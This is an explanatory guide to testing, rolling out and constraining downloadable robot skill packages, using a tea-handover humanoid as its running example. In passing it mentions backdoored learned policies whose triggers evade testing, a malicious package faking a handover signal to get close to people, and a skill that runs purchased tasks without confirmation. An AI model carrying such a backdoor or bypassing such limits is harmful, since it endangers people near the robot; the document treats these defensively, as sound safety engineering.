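A scanner reads a package without running it. Two packages on ClawHub that control robots show what this can find.

ClawHub's *box2robot-skills* lets a software agent operate a robot arm. NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner reported six problems with it. The most serious was a command that makes the arm perform a purchased third-party task without asking for confirmation. The scanner also found that users could type passwords on the command line, where other programs may read them, and that the instructions for moving the arm lacked warnings about collisions and pinched fingers. An operator would want to know about these problems, but the scanner did not move the arm, so its report doesn't show how the arm behaves when the package runs.

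The *Robotics* package on ClawHub lets users control Unitree robots through messaging apps. OpenClaw's scanner rated it "Benign", with medium confidence, because its code matches its description. Another accurately described package could get the same rating and still make a robot walk into someone.

Scanners can check even less when the package is a learned policy. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers on skills for software agents, lists unit tests among the checks for skills written as code. For skills stored as model weights, it lists only a behavioural probe, which in practice means running the skill and watching what happens. Scanning cup-handover is still worthwhile because files in some weight formats can run hidden code when opened.

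### Simulation with varied scenes

In a simulator, a robot can spill tea thousands of times without hurting anybody, and the tester can rearrange the kitchen between runs. The tester has to record more than whether the robot finished its task.

*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four policies 30 times in each of 97 simulated scenes, all containing a hazard that the robot could avoid. In one scene, a robot arm has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle rests on the can. If the arm moves the can without first removing the bottle, the bottle falls, but an ordinary benchmark still records a success because the can is on the plate. The policies completed the task in 33.7% of runs, but only 9.8% of runs were both complete and safe, so about 71% of the successes were unsafe.

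That figure doesn't predict how often a robot would cause harm in an ordinary kitchen, since every scene contained a hazard. The policies did worst when they had to deal with something before starting, as with the bottle, and broke the safety rule in about 92% of those runs. The equivalent for cup-handover might be a person whose hands are already full.

Safety instructions hardly helped. A general instruction to be safe raised the share of runs completed safely to 10.1%, but describing the exact hazard lowered it to 5.9%, mainly because the policies completed fewer tasks.

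*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety rules to two existing benchmarks. A run counted as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeded 200 newtons, the robot moved a nearby object by more than 5 mm, or it tilted something it was carrying by more than 15 degrees. On tabletop tasks, fifteen policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, but 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe. In simulated kitchens, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one rule, depending on the policy. The policy with the highest success rate in the kitchens, 81.9%, ranked sixth out of nine for safety.

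Some of these violations are trivial, such as pushing a salt shaker 6 mm. In one kitchen task, every successful run of every policy broke a rule, which may mean that the rules don't suit the task. The scenes also contained no people. A 200-newton limit would be useless for cup-handover, whose manifest limits the hand's force on a person to 15 newtons. Testers should therefore use the method but set their own limits.

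Fan and colleagues also used pairs of successful runs from their results, one safe and one unsafe, to train a policy to prefer the safe one. Its share of safe runs on one group of tasks rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%. This is a good use of a benchmark, but a store should keep some of its test scenes private so that publishers can't train on them.

Software can also generate the scenes. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) describes a benchmark that creates safety-critical situations by varying their parameters. For cup-handover, these might include the person's height, the amount of tea, the lighting and whether the person pulls their hand back. This covers combinations that nobody would set up by hand. However, the software varies only what it has been given, so if nobody thought of including a wheelchair, no run will contain one.

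### What vendors promise

The vendor promise that Jena and colleagues quote, "every skill is scanned, tested, and verified", sounds as if it covers all of this. Forstner (2026) goes further in *The software awakening of the chassis*, an article for the software consultancy Zenitech, claiming without evidence that in today's robot stores "Every single line of code is tested in thousands of virtual physics simulations". This is not true of the Reachy Mini store, where publishers can skip even the check of an app's structure.

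Jena and colleagues object that verifying a skill written as code is undecidable in general, which means that no method can give the right answer for every program. A store can largely avoid this problem by refusing any program it can't verify. Their other objection, that a skill's effect depends on the scene where it runs, is harder to answer. In the coffee can example, the same movement is harmless on one table and knocks over a bottle on another. A vendor could therefore test every skill in good faith and still know little about what will happen in a particular kitchen.

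A more useful promise would include the number of trials and failures, what counted as a failure, the scenes and the robot model. Humanoid.guide expects operators to ask how Unitree handles testing, compatibility, rollback and approval before they treat downloads as routine.

### Supervised trials on hardware

Trials on a real robot can reveal what the simulator gets wrong, such as how slippery a cup is or how late a motor responds. In a small pilot on a real SO-101 arm, Fan and colleagues found that 4 of 26 successful runs (15%) were unsafe. With so few runs, the true share could plausibly be from 6% to 34%.

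For cup-handover, the first trials should use an empty cup and a dummy hand with a force sensor. Adult volunteers can then take cups of cold water while a supervisor holds a stop button. Pressing the button should put the humanoid into its safe state rather than cut its power. The volunteers should let go too early, pull away and reach for the cup from the wrong side. If the package might run in a nursery, the testers should use a child-sized dummy, not a child.

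Somebody also has to judge each run, and video alone is not a reliable way to do it. Wang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, tested how well three AI models could identify present and imminent collisions from images. The best model scored 56% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. An expert human scored 74% on the same clips. Dangerous contact can also be very short. In the simulations by Fan and colleagues, forces typically exceeded the limit for no more than 200 milliseconds at a time. Testers should therefore measure force directly and use video to work out what went wrong.

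### How many trials are enough?

Suppose cup-handover completes 300 supervised trials without a harmful event. If the true chance of harm is p per handover, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 300 trials, the bound is about 1% per handover. The fleet performs 48,000 handovers a day, so a 1% rate would mean 480 harmful events a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials can't show that.

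To show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 handovers cause harm, testers need about 300,000 handovers without a harmful event. One robot performing a handover every minute, day and night, would need about seven months. If one harmful event occurs during testing, they need about 474,000 handovers in total. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would still mean a harmful event about every two days across the fleet. To show that the fleet will cause no more than one a year, testers would need about 53 million handovers without a harmful event, which is three years of work for all 1,000 robots.

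The calculation is also valid only if the trials resemble real use. Three hundred handovers to the same three engineers are little evidence of how the robot will perform with people who are frail, distracted or very young. A simulator can produce 300,000 runs much faster, but the bound then applies only to simulated handovers. If the simulator uses the wrong friction for a wet cup, all 300,000 runs will contain the same error.

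Testers can learn more from a limited number of trials by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose people pull their hand back at the last moment in 1% of handovers. This would happen about three times in 300 ordinary trials. If volunteers pull back in all 300 trials and nobody is harmed, the upper bound on the rate of harm in that situation is 1%. The situation then adds at most 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000, to the overall rate. That is about five events a day instead of 480. The other 99% of handovers still need their own tests.

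Testing can therefore rule out common faults and find specific dangers for the publisher to fix, but it can't show that a grade 3 package is safe enough for a large fleet, particularly since each retrained version needs new trials. It also can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the tests. Cup-handover also needs limits outside the package, so that a rare fault does less harm.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

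Once a package is in use, most later submissions will be updates, and testers can ask the easier question of whether the new version is worse than the old one. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well software can answer this question, using a simulated two-armed robot learning to put a peg in a hole. In each of four training runs, the robot's software went through 13 rounds of updates. The researchers spoiled three updates per run, 12 in total, by adding random noise to the weights.

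A release gate compared each new version with the one in use. Both attempted the task 30 times, and the gate accepted the new version only if its average reward, a score for progress on the task, was no more than 10% lower. The gate stopped all 12 updates that the researchers had spoiled with noise. This was nearly guaranteed, because they had chosen enough noise to lower the reward by more than 10%. The spoiled versions scored 16% to 36% lower than the versions they would have replaced.

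The gate also refused 22.5% of the updates that the researchers had not altered. The rate was 0% in two of the four runs, 40% in another and 50% in the last. Some of these refusals may have been correct, since ordinary training can make a policy worse, but the researchers did not determine how many. Testing each version 120 times instead of 30 would halve the random error in the averages and should prevent some mistaken refusals, but it would take four times as long.

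The researchers also tested rollback, which returns a robot to an earlier version. This time they released every update without a gate, and a detector restored the previous version whenever the reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three. The detector caught 9 of the 12 bad updates and raised no false alarms.

All three misses came from the same run, in which the bad updates lowered the reward by 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, all below the 15% threshold. To find out why, Qin and colleagues took the final version from each run and added different amounts of noise. The amount used in the main experiment lowered the reward by an average of 23% to 28% in two of the runs, but by only about 18% in the other two, one of which was the run with the misses. When the average loss is that close to the threshold, ordinary variation can easily keep a bad update below it. At 40% of that noise or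 less, the detector did not react in any run.

An operator who sets such a limit decides how much worse a new version may perform. For cup-handover, a 10% tolerance would be far too high. If version 1.4 succeeds in 99.9% of handovers, the gate could accept a new version that succeeds in only 90%, which would mean about 4,800 failures a day instead of 48. Thirty attempts are also too few to reveal rare harm. A fault that occurs once in 100 handovers would not appear in 74% of such tests.

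The gate should count harmful events and completed tasks separately. In the same study, a safety shield prevented nearly all violations on most tasks, but only by stopping the robot from doing its work.

### Releasing to a few robots first

In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to a few robots and extends it to the rest only if the results are acceptable. The example schedule below is for cup-handover and assumes that each robot performs 48 handovers a day. The third column gives the chance that a fault occurring once in 10,000 handovers will appear at least once. The last two columns apply if the stage passes without a harmful event.

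| Stage | Handovers | Chance of seeing the fault | 95% upper bound | Harmful events a day across the fleet at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised trials | 300 | 3% | 1 in 100 | 480 |
| 10 robots for a week | 3,360 | 29% | 1 in 1,120 | 43 |
| 100 robots for a week | 33,600 | 97% | 1 in 11,200 | 4.3 |
| All 1,000 robots for a week | 336,000 | Almost 100% | 1 in 112,000 | 0.4 |

The stage with 100 robots is the first that will probably reveal the fault, but only once the fault has affected people. If the operator needs two days to notice the problem and withdraw the version, 100 robots will have caused about one harmful event, while the whole fleet would have caused about ten.

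The first robots to receive the package should differ from one another and include every hardware revision on which it will run. A week without faults on ten robots in the publisher's own offices would be weaker evidence than the same result in homes, hospitals and cafés, because faults are less likely to appear in the offices. Supervisors should stay nearby during the first week, since the earlier trials ruled out only very frequent faults.

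The operator should keep an equal number of similar robots on the old version for comparison. Suppose the old version drops one cup in 1,000 and the new version drops two. Over a week, ten robots on each version would drop about three and seven cups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100 robots on each version, the numbers would be about 34 and 67, a difference that is hard to explain by chance.

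The operator should also write down in advance what will stop the release. For cup-handover, the release should stop at once if anyone is injured, or if the force on a person exceeds 15 newtons, even if nobody complains. Without a written rule, people who have already announced a launch date may find reasons to carry on.

An urgent fix may have to move through the stages in hours, especially if the old version is hurting people. The operator can do this more safely by using a larger number of supervised robots in the first stage than by skipping that stage.

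The 100 robots that contact the platform only once a week should get a new version last, because an instruction to remove it could take a week to reach them.

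## Limiting what a package can make the robot do

Because testing can't rule out every rare fault or backdoor, the robot needs limits that hold even when a package has one. These limits have to be outside the package, where neither the policy nor its publisher can change them, and stay the same when the package is updated. A speed limit that the policy learned in training is no substitute, because the next round of training may weaken it.

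A package may tighten the robot's existing limits but should never loosen them. Suppose the robot maker allows a hand speed of 2 metres a second, the operator allows 0.4 and cup-handover's manifest specifies 0.5. The safety layer should apply the lowest figure, 0.4. If a later manifest specifies 1.5, the limit will still be 0.4.

Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit argues that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something has already gone wrong earlier in its decision-making (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*). That is a good reason both to improve the policy and to give the robot limits, which matter only when the policy has failed.

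### Five kinds of limit

| Limit | Example for cup-handover | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Motor torque and joint range | Shoulder torque at most 20 newton-metres | A blow from an arm moving within its range |
| Speed and force near people | Hand speed at most 0.4 m/s; push at most 15 newtons | Tea spilling from a slow hand |
| Keep-out zone | No part of the robot within half a metre of the stove | Harm anywhere else in the kitchen |
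| Task permissions | Right arm only; no network | Misuse of the right arm |
| Emergency stop | A supervisor presses a button | Harm done before anyone presses it |

Motor limits are the hardest for a package to get around, but they are crude. At full stretch, the shoulder has to supply about 12 newton-metres just to hold up a 3 kg arm and a half-kilogram cup. If the motor drive allows 20 newton-metres, the arm can press down with 32, because the weight of the arm and cup adds its 12 to the motor's 20. A hand 60 cm from the shoulder would then press with about 53 newtons, well over the 15 that the manifest allows on a person.

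A keep-out zone is only as accurate as the robot's estimate of its own position. If the estimate is off by 30 cm, the zone is too. An emergency stop depends on how quickly a person reacts. If someone takes one second to press the button, a robot hand moving at 0.4 metres a second travels 40 cm first.

### Enforcing permissions while the package runs

In ROS 2, programs exchange messages over named channels called topics, and by default any program on the network can publish to any topic. A downloaded package could therefore send commands straight to the arm driver and bypass the safety layer.

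SROS2, a set of security tools for ROS 2, can close this route. The operator gives each program its own key and certificate, and a signed file listing the topics it may read or write. The messaging software then blocks access to all other topics. Cup-handover might be allowed to read the camera and the force sensor, and to publish only to a topic for requested arm movements. Only the safety layer would be allowed to publish to the topic that carries commands to the arm driver.

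The operator has to switch this protection on and choose the enforcing mode. In the permissive mode, a program without security files starts without protection. Each package should also run as a separate process, because programs that share a process can share its permissions.

SROS2 checks which topic a message uses but not whether its contents are sensible, so a request to move the arm at 5 metres a second passes as easily as one for 0.1. It also does not stop a program from opening an ordinary internet connection or writing directly to the motor hardware. To block these, the operator needs operating system restrictions, such as a container with no access to either.

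### How far away the robot has to stay

Safety engineers use the protective separation distance to decide how close a person may come before a robot has to start stopping. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share space with people. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, took over the specification's safety requirements. The formula is

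S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The example values below are for a robot that moves at 0.5 metres a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes for 0.3 seconds.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.075 m |
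| C | How far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m |
| Z_d | Possible error in the person's measured position | 0.05 m |
| Z_r | Possible error in the robot's own position | 0.02 m |
| S | Total | 0.935 m |

The 1.6 metres a second is a standard walking speed, used when the person's actual speed isn't measured. The person's movement accounts for more than two thirds of the distance, so the best way to shorten it is to stop the robot sooner. If the robot moves at half the speed and brakes equally hard, it stops in half the time, and the distance falls to 0.61 metres. A humanoid that needs a second to stop because it has to finish its step would require 2.23 metres at the original speed.

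The formula assumes that the sensor detects the person. Cass gives the example of a difficult place, a home with children, pets, clutter and changing light, where a robot may detect only part of a person or miss the person entirely. Increasing S doesn't help with a child the camera has missed.

### Slowing down before the limit

A robot that follows only this rule works at full speed until somebody crosses the line and then stops. A control barrier function slows it gradually instead. The engineer defines a safety margin h, which must never reach zero, and requires

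dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant. The smaller the margin, the more slowly the robot may use it up.

Suppose the hand must stay at least 0.2 metres from a person, so that h = d − 0.2, where d is the distance between them in metres, and α is 2 per second. At a distance of 0.5 metres, h is 0.3 and the hand may approach at up to 2 × 0.3, or 0.6 metres a second. At 0.3 metres it may approach at up to 0.2 metres a second, and at 0.2 metres it may not approach. If the hand starts at 0.5 metres and always approaches at the highest permitted speed, its margin after t seconds is h(0)·e^(−αt), which shrinks from 0.3 to 0.04 metres in the first second but never reaches zero.

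The safety layer applies the rule by finding the permitted velocity closest to the one the policy requested:

minimise |u − u_policy|², subject to n·u ≤ αh

Here u is the hand's velocity, u_policy is the velocity the policy outputs, and n is the direction towards the person, who is standing still. If the policy outputs 0.8 metres a second towards the person and 0.3 sideways, the layer lowers the speed towards the person to 0.6 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The operator's general speed limit still applies.

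When the person also moves towards the robot, their speed counts against the allowance. If they reach out at 0.4 metres a second, the robot's hand may approach at only 0.2. If they reach out at 1 metre a second, the hand has to retreat at 0.4. A robot with its back to a wall may be unable to retreat, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

The choice of α also depends on how hard the motors can brake. With α at 2, a hand that follows the limit from 0.5 metres has to slow down by 1.2 metres a second every second, which is easy. With α at 10, it could approach at 3 metres a second and would have to slow down 25 times as hard. The engineer should also increase the minimum distance to allow for measurement delay. If the position measurement is 0.1 seconds old and the gap is closing at 0.6 metres a second, the person is already 6 cm closer than measured, so the increase should be at least 6 cm.

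### Contact limits for a handover

A robot that always stays 0.2 metres away from people cannot hand anyone a cup, so for cup-handover the safety layer has to limit what happens when the robot touches someone.

ISO/TS 15066 sets limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body. It also treats a collision as a moving mass hitting a spring, which gives a peak force of

F = v√(μk), with μ = 1 ÷ (1/m_h + 1/m_r)

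where v is the speed at contact, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_h and m_r are the moving masses of the body part and the robot. For a human hand, the specification uses a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre. With a 3 kg robot arm, μ is 0.5 kg.

At 0.5 metres a second, the speed limit in cup-handover's manifest, the peak contact force is about 97 newtons. This is within the specification's limit of 280 newtons for a brief knock to the hand, but more than six times the 15 newtons that the manifest allows. The manifest's speed and force limits are therefore incompatible unless the robot slows down before contact. A force sensor would not solve the problem, because the force peaks about 4 milliseconds after contact, before most robots could react.

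To stay below 15 newtons, the hand must make contact at no more than 0.08 metres a second, so the last 10 cm would take at least 1.3 seconds. A soft cover with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre would raise the permitted speed to about 0.3 metres a second. The shape of the contact also matters, because 15 newtons is a gentle push from a flat palm but can cut when applied through the edge of a chipped cup.

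The relaxed rule should apply only between the robot's right hand and the hand of the person taking the cup. The distance rule should still protect that person's face and everyone else nearby. The safety layer itself should detect when a handover has begun, for example by recognising an open hand held out towards the cup. If packages could signal a handover, a malicious package could do so at any time to bring the robot close to someone.

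### Switching to a trusted controller

A barrier function corrects individual commands, whereas the Simplex design replaces the whole controller. An untrusted controller, such as a learned policy, runs the robot until a monitor detects danger, and then a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over. In their study of skill updates, Qin and colleagues describe their safety layer as a coarser relative of Simplex, since it filters commands without switching controllers.

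The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still prevent the accident. Suppose a humanoid is walking towards a staircase at 0.8 metres per second, and its trusted controller can slow it by 0.5 metres per second each second. It needs 0.8² ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 0.64 metres to stop, plus 0.08 metres for a delay of 0.1 seconds, or 0.72 metres in total. If the monitor switches only when the stairs are half a metre away, the controller can't prevent the fall.

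Switching to the trusted controller too early makes the robot repeatedly abandon work that it would have finished safely. The engineer also needs to set a stricter condition for handing control back than for taking it away, or the two controllers may alternate several times a second. After a takeover, cup-handover should restart from a pose in its training, because it may behave unpredictably from the pose the trusted controller left the robot in. The trusted controller can also take over if the platform revokes a package in the middle of a handover.

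### Why switching off is dangerous

Engineers distinguish three ways to stop a machine. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brings it to rest and leaves the power on. A robot arm that is bolted to the floor and has brakes on its joints can usually use a category 0 stop safely.

Cutting power to a standing humanoid's motors doesn't stop it safely, because the motors keep it upright. If a 60 kg robot has its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases about 530 joules, more than a thousand times the kinetic energy of a 3 kg arm moving at half a metre a second. A stiff body of that height doubles its lean about every 0.2 seconds, so a person reaching to take a cup of tea from the robot has little time to step back.

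By its third generation, Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid for factories and warehouses, had only a remote emergency stop as a safety function, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. The company then added an external safety controller, but the robot would fall, and could hurt someone, if it had trouble communicating with the controller. A humanoid therefore needs a safety controller on board, and a lost connection should start a controlled stop.

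Digit later got a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has stopped gently without falling over (heise online, *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*). In September 2026 Agility Robotics presented a successor, Digit 5, for work close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). Digit 5 drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner (Tangermann, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, 2026). On its knees it has less far to fall, so it can lose power with less risk to anyone nearby.

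Kneeling is a poor first response for a robot that is holding hot tea over somebody's lap. Cup-handover's manifest specifies standing still and keeping hold of the cup, which is sensible as long as the robot can balance. If the battery is running out, the robot should move the cup away from the person, put it down if it can, and then kneel. If the hand is squeezing someone's fingers against the cup, the safety layer has to reduce the grip force first.

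The safety controller can also fail. Digit's controller meets performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. At this level, a safety function fails dangerously once every one million to ten million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots running round the clock accumulates 8.76 million hours a year, so its operator should expect about one to nine such failures a year for each safety function. A failure hurts somebody only if the robot needs that function before anyone notices and repairs the fault.

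### What the standards cover

Which safety standard applies to cup-handover depends on where the robot works.

| Standard | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robots and the workplaces built around them | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use | 2014 edition; replacement in final approval in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots at industrial sites | Committee draft in June 2026 |

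ISO 10218-1:2025 covers the robot as an incomplete machine. It excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished application, from design and installation to disposal. According to Servo Dynamics' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*, the new edition requires more than twenty safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition. ANSI, the US standards institute, also lists cybersecurity requirements and a maximum-force test for robots in one of two new safety classes.

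As the component maker IDEC explains, the 2025 edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" and refers to collaborative applications instead. The change suits robots with downloadable behaviours, because the same humanoid may be safe with one package and dangerous with another. It also means an operator who installs cup-handover may have changed the application and should assess its risks again.

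ISO 13482 covers robots that serve tea in a home or a café. The new version takes account of the conditions for physical contact between people and robots, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, which listed it as a final draft in June 2026. The testing company Intertek already advertises a webinar on an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026", so operators should check which edition is current.

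Neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 was written to address the risk of a robot falling. In a study of humanoids, the engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable without active control. BSI, the British standards body, gives the same reason for developing ISO 25785-1, since ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial use.

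ISO's new standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will cover robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't cover a humanoid in a café. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from Novanta, a company in the working group, gives July 2025 as the start of development and a three-year timeline, which suggests publication in mid-2028. The German standards body DIN lists a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt the ISO standard as a European one.

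Robots may well leave their cages before then. Koetsier expects the first humanoids to do so within 18 months of October 2026. China also plans at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, some of them on safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Until these standards exist, an operator has to ask the robot maker how the robot stops, how long stopping takes and what happens when the robot loses power.

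### A shield that stopped the robot

In their study of skill updates, Qin and colleagues injected unsafe commands into six simulated tasks, running each task 50 times with a safety shield on and 50 times with it off. The shield removed between 98.2% and 100% of the violations on the five tasks with one arm. On the sixth task, which used two arms, it removed only 34.9% because it monitored just one of them.

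With the shield on, the robot completed none of the six tasks, but it also failed five of them in every run without the shield. Four of those five used untrained policies. On the sixth, a two-armed task, success fell from 2% (one run in 50) to zero. The discarded commands are better evidence of the shield's effect. Depending on the task, the shield completely discarded 75% to 100% of commands, so the robot broke few rules because it hardly moved.

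The main cause was a misplaced keep-out zone. The researchers had set a zone that extended 5 cm in each direction from the centre of the workspace, and the software added an 8 cm margin, creating a 26 cm square in the middle of the area where the arm had to work. Whenever the arm was inside this square, the shield replaced the whole command with zeros, even if the command would have moved the arm out. A barrier function would have let the arm leave, because moving outwards increases the safety margin.

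A software bug also kept the shield from receiving the position of the robot's hand, because the simulator didn't pass it on under the name the program looked for. The program used zero for every coordinate instead. That point was inside the keep-out zone, so the shield would have blocked every command wherever the arm was. The researchers fixed the bug before the measured runs and supplied real positions. The robot still completed nothing, so the misplaced zone was enough to cause the failure by itself.

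Two simple checks would have caught these mistakes, but neither existed. One replays a movement that engineers know to be safe and confirms that the shield allows it. The other compares the position the shield receives with the position the robot reports. The original test also recorded violations but not completed tasks, so a shield that stopped the robot entirely would have received a perfect score.

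The shield's "force limit" was also flawed, because it didn't measure force. It multiplied the size of the movement command by 15 and compared the result with 20 newtons, which made it in effect a second speed limit. An operator who wants to know whether cup-handover's 15-newton limit works should push a force gauge against the robot's hand rather than rely on the setting's name.

### Watching a package from outside

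*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader design by largely the same team, which puts a separate layer between the software that plans a robot's actions and the packages that carry them out. The layer first checks whether the package may run at this site. It then compares the request with rules on force, speed, zones and human approval, and can allow it, restrict it, refuse it or refer it to a person. While the package runs, a monitor checks for broken rules. A recovery manager can then pause the robot, try again, return it to an earlier safe position or call a person.

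The researchers compared this layer with several alternatives in simulation, running 1,000 trials per method. One alternative was modelled on RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plan before it starts. Another put the safety checks inside each package.

| Result | Checks before the start | Checks inside the package | Separate layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions blocked | 96.2% | 59.5% | 96.2% |
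| Violations detected during the task | 0% | 35.1% | 61.3% |
| Violations that continued unsafely | 100% | 64.9% | 22.2% |
| Successful recoveries from failure | 38.3% | 58.0% | 90.7% |

In the first row, checking in advance appears to work equally well with or without a watcher. The separate layer does better in the other rows, but these results are weak evidence of how it would perform on a real robot. The simulated watcher detected each violation with a preset probability of 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the type of site. These average 60%, so the 61.3% result mostly reflects the researchers' settings.

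The watcher detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close. It checked for people only at sites marked as shared with humans, one of four equally likely site types. An operator of cup-handover would have to make sure this setting was always on. When the researchers raised the detection probability to 100% everywhere, the watcher caught 96.4% of all violations and none continued unsafely. They chose lower settings to avoid false alarms but did not report how many false alarms the higher setting caused.

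The layer also refused no legitimate requests. The researchers attribute this to the clear line between permitted and forbidden actions in their simulation, and they expect some mistaken refusals in real use.

If the layer crashes, the design halts all actions. On a humanoid, that has to mean a controlled stop, because withholding commands from the legs would make it fall. The design also leaves the fastest reactions to the motor controller or the hardware. The layer can allow or block a handover and interrupt it when a child runs up, but the limits on speed and force have to work at a lower level.

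### A learned filter on a real arm

Some dangers are hard to express as a distance or a force. A rule can limit how far a robot tilts a cup of tea, but whether the tea spills also depends on how full the cup is and how suddenly it moves.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for dangers of this kind and tested it on a real Franka arm. They first trained a world model, which predicts the results of an action, on recordings of successes, failures and random movements. They then taught the filter to recognise when the model predicted a failure and to estimate whether the arm could still avoid it. If a requested action would make failure unavoidable, the filter substituted a safer one. The filter could keep the arm from spilling the contents of a bag, and it worked with both learned policies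 and a person steering the arm.

For cup-handover, engineers could record the failures using cold water, with nobody in reach. The filter would still depend on a learned model, which may be wrong about a cup unlike any in its recordings. The filter should therefore work inside fixed limits on speed and force that apply to every cup.

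## Recording what ran and what happened

Speed and force limits make injuries less likely but don't prevent all of them. If someone scalds a hand during a handover, the operator needs the robot's records to decide whether to withdraw cup-handover, repair the robot or change the site.

| Question after an injury | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|
| Which package and version was live? | Event log: hash of the files the robot loaded |
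| Who signed it? | Event log: the key that the install gate accepted |
| What did the robot sense? | Motion buffer: joint, force and camera readings |
| What did the package command? | Motion buffer: every requested movement |
| What did the safety layer change? | Event log for the fact, motion buffer for the detail |
| Who intervened? | Event log: stop buttons, remote control, changed settings |

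The event log is a permanent list of short entries. The motion buffer holds detailed data briefly, and the robot keeps overwriting it unless something worth saving happens.

### How much to store

Suppose the robot has 30 joints and stores three 4-byte values for each, 500 times a second: the position the package requested, the position the safety layer sent to the motor, and the position the joint reached. This takes 30 × 3 × 4 × 500 = 180,000 bytes (180 kB) a second, or 648 MB an hour. At that rate, 1,000 robots would produce about 15.6 TB a day. A buffer of only the last 60 seconds needs 10.8 MB per robot.

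Video takes far more space than joint data. In *ros2probe*, Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested recording tools with a camera that sent 30 compressed images a second, each 150 kB. One such camera would add 270 MB to a 60-second buffer, 25 times as much as the data from all the joints combined.

The event log is small enough to keep for years. *Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) describes a robot log whose entries take about 634 bytes each. At ten entries per handover and 48 handovers a day, a robot would write about 111 MB a year.

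Sixty seconds may be too short. If the person reports the scald two minutes later, the robot will already have overwritten the data. Ten minutes of joint data would still take only 108 MB. US car regulators had to make a similar correction. Their 2006 rule required event recorders to keep five seconds of data before a crash, sampled twice a second, but a 2022 study found that this often missed critical manoeuvres. Starting in September 2028, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) phases in a requirement for 20 seconds at ten samples a second, which raises the number of samples of each measurement from 10 to 200.

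Carmakers objected that they would need larger power reserves, because a crash can cut the power before the recorder has saved its buffer. Robots have the same problem, since an emergency stop that also cuts power to the computer could erase the evidence of why someone pressed it. At 20 MB a second, saving the joint data takes about half a second and saving one camera's video another 13.5 seconds, so the recorder should have its own small battery.

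### A sample entry

An event log entry for cup-handover might look like this:

```yaml
entry: 20417
time: 2026-12-04 10:15:32.418 UTC
robot: unit 412, model A, hardware revision 2, firmware 3.2
package: cup-handover 1.4.0
package_hash: sha256:7be1...c09a
signing_key: ed25519:51d2...8f30
event: contact force above limit
force_newtons: {limit: 15, measured: 19}
hand_speed_m_per_s: {requested: 0.45, allowed: 0.08, measured: 0.10}
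human_action: none in the previous 60 s
motion_buffer: sha256:e402...771b
previous_entry: sha256:90ac...4d15
this_entry: sha256:1f6d...b2e8
```

The package requested a speed of 0.45 metres a second. The safety layer cut this to 0.08, but the hand was still moving at 0.10 when it touched the person, and it pressed with 19 newtons. The operator should therefore examine the arm's braking and the safety layer as well as the package. If a supervisor presses the stop button a second later, the robot records that in a new entry and does not change the existing one.

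### Recorders that already exist

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" in 2017, a robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) left open which data it should record, how often, over what period, and how to protect people's privacy.

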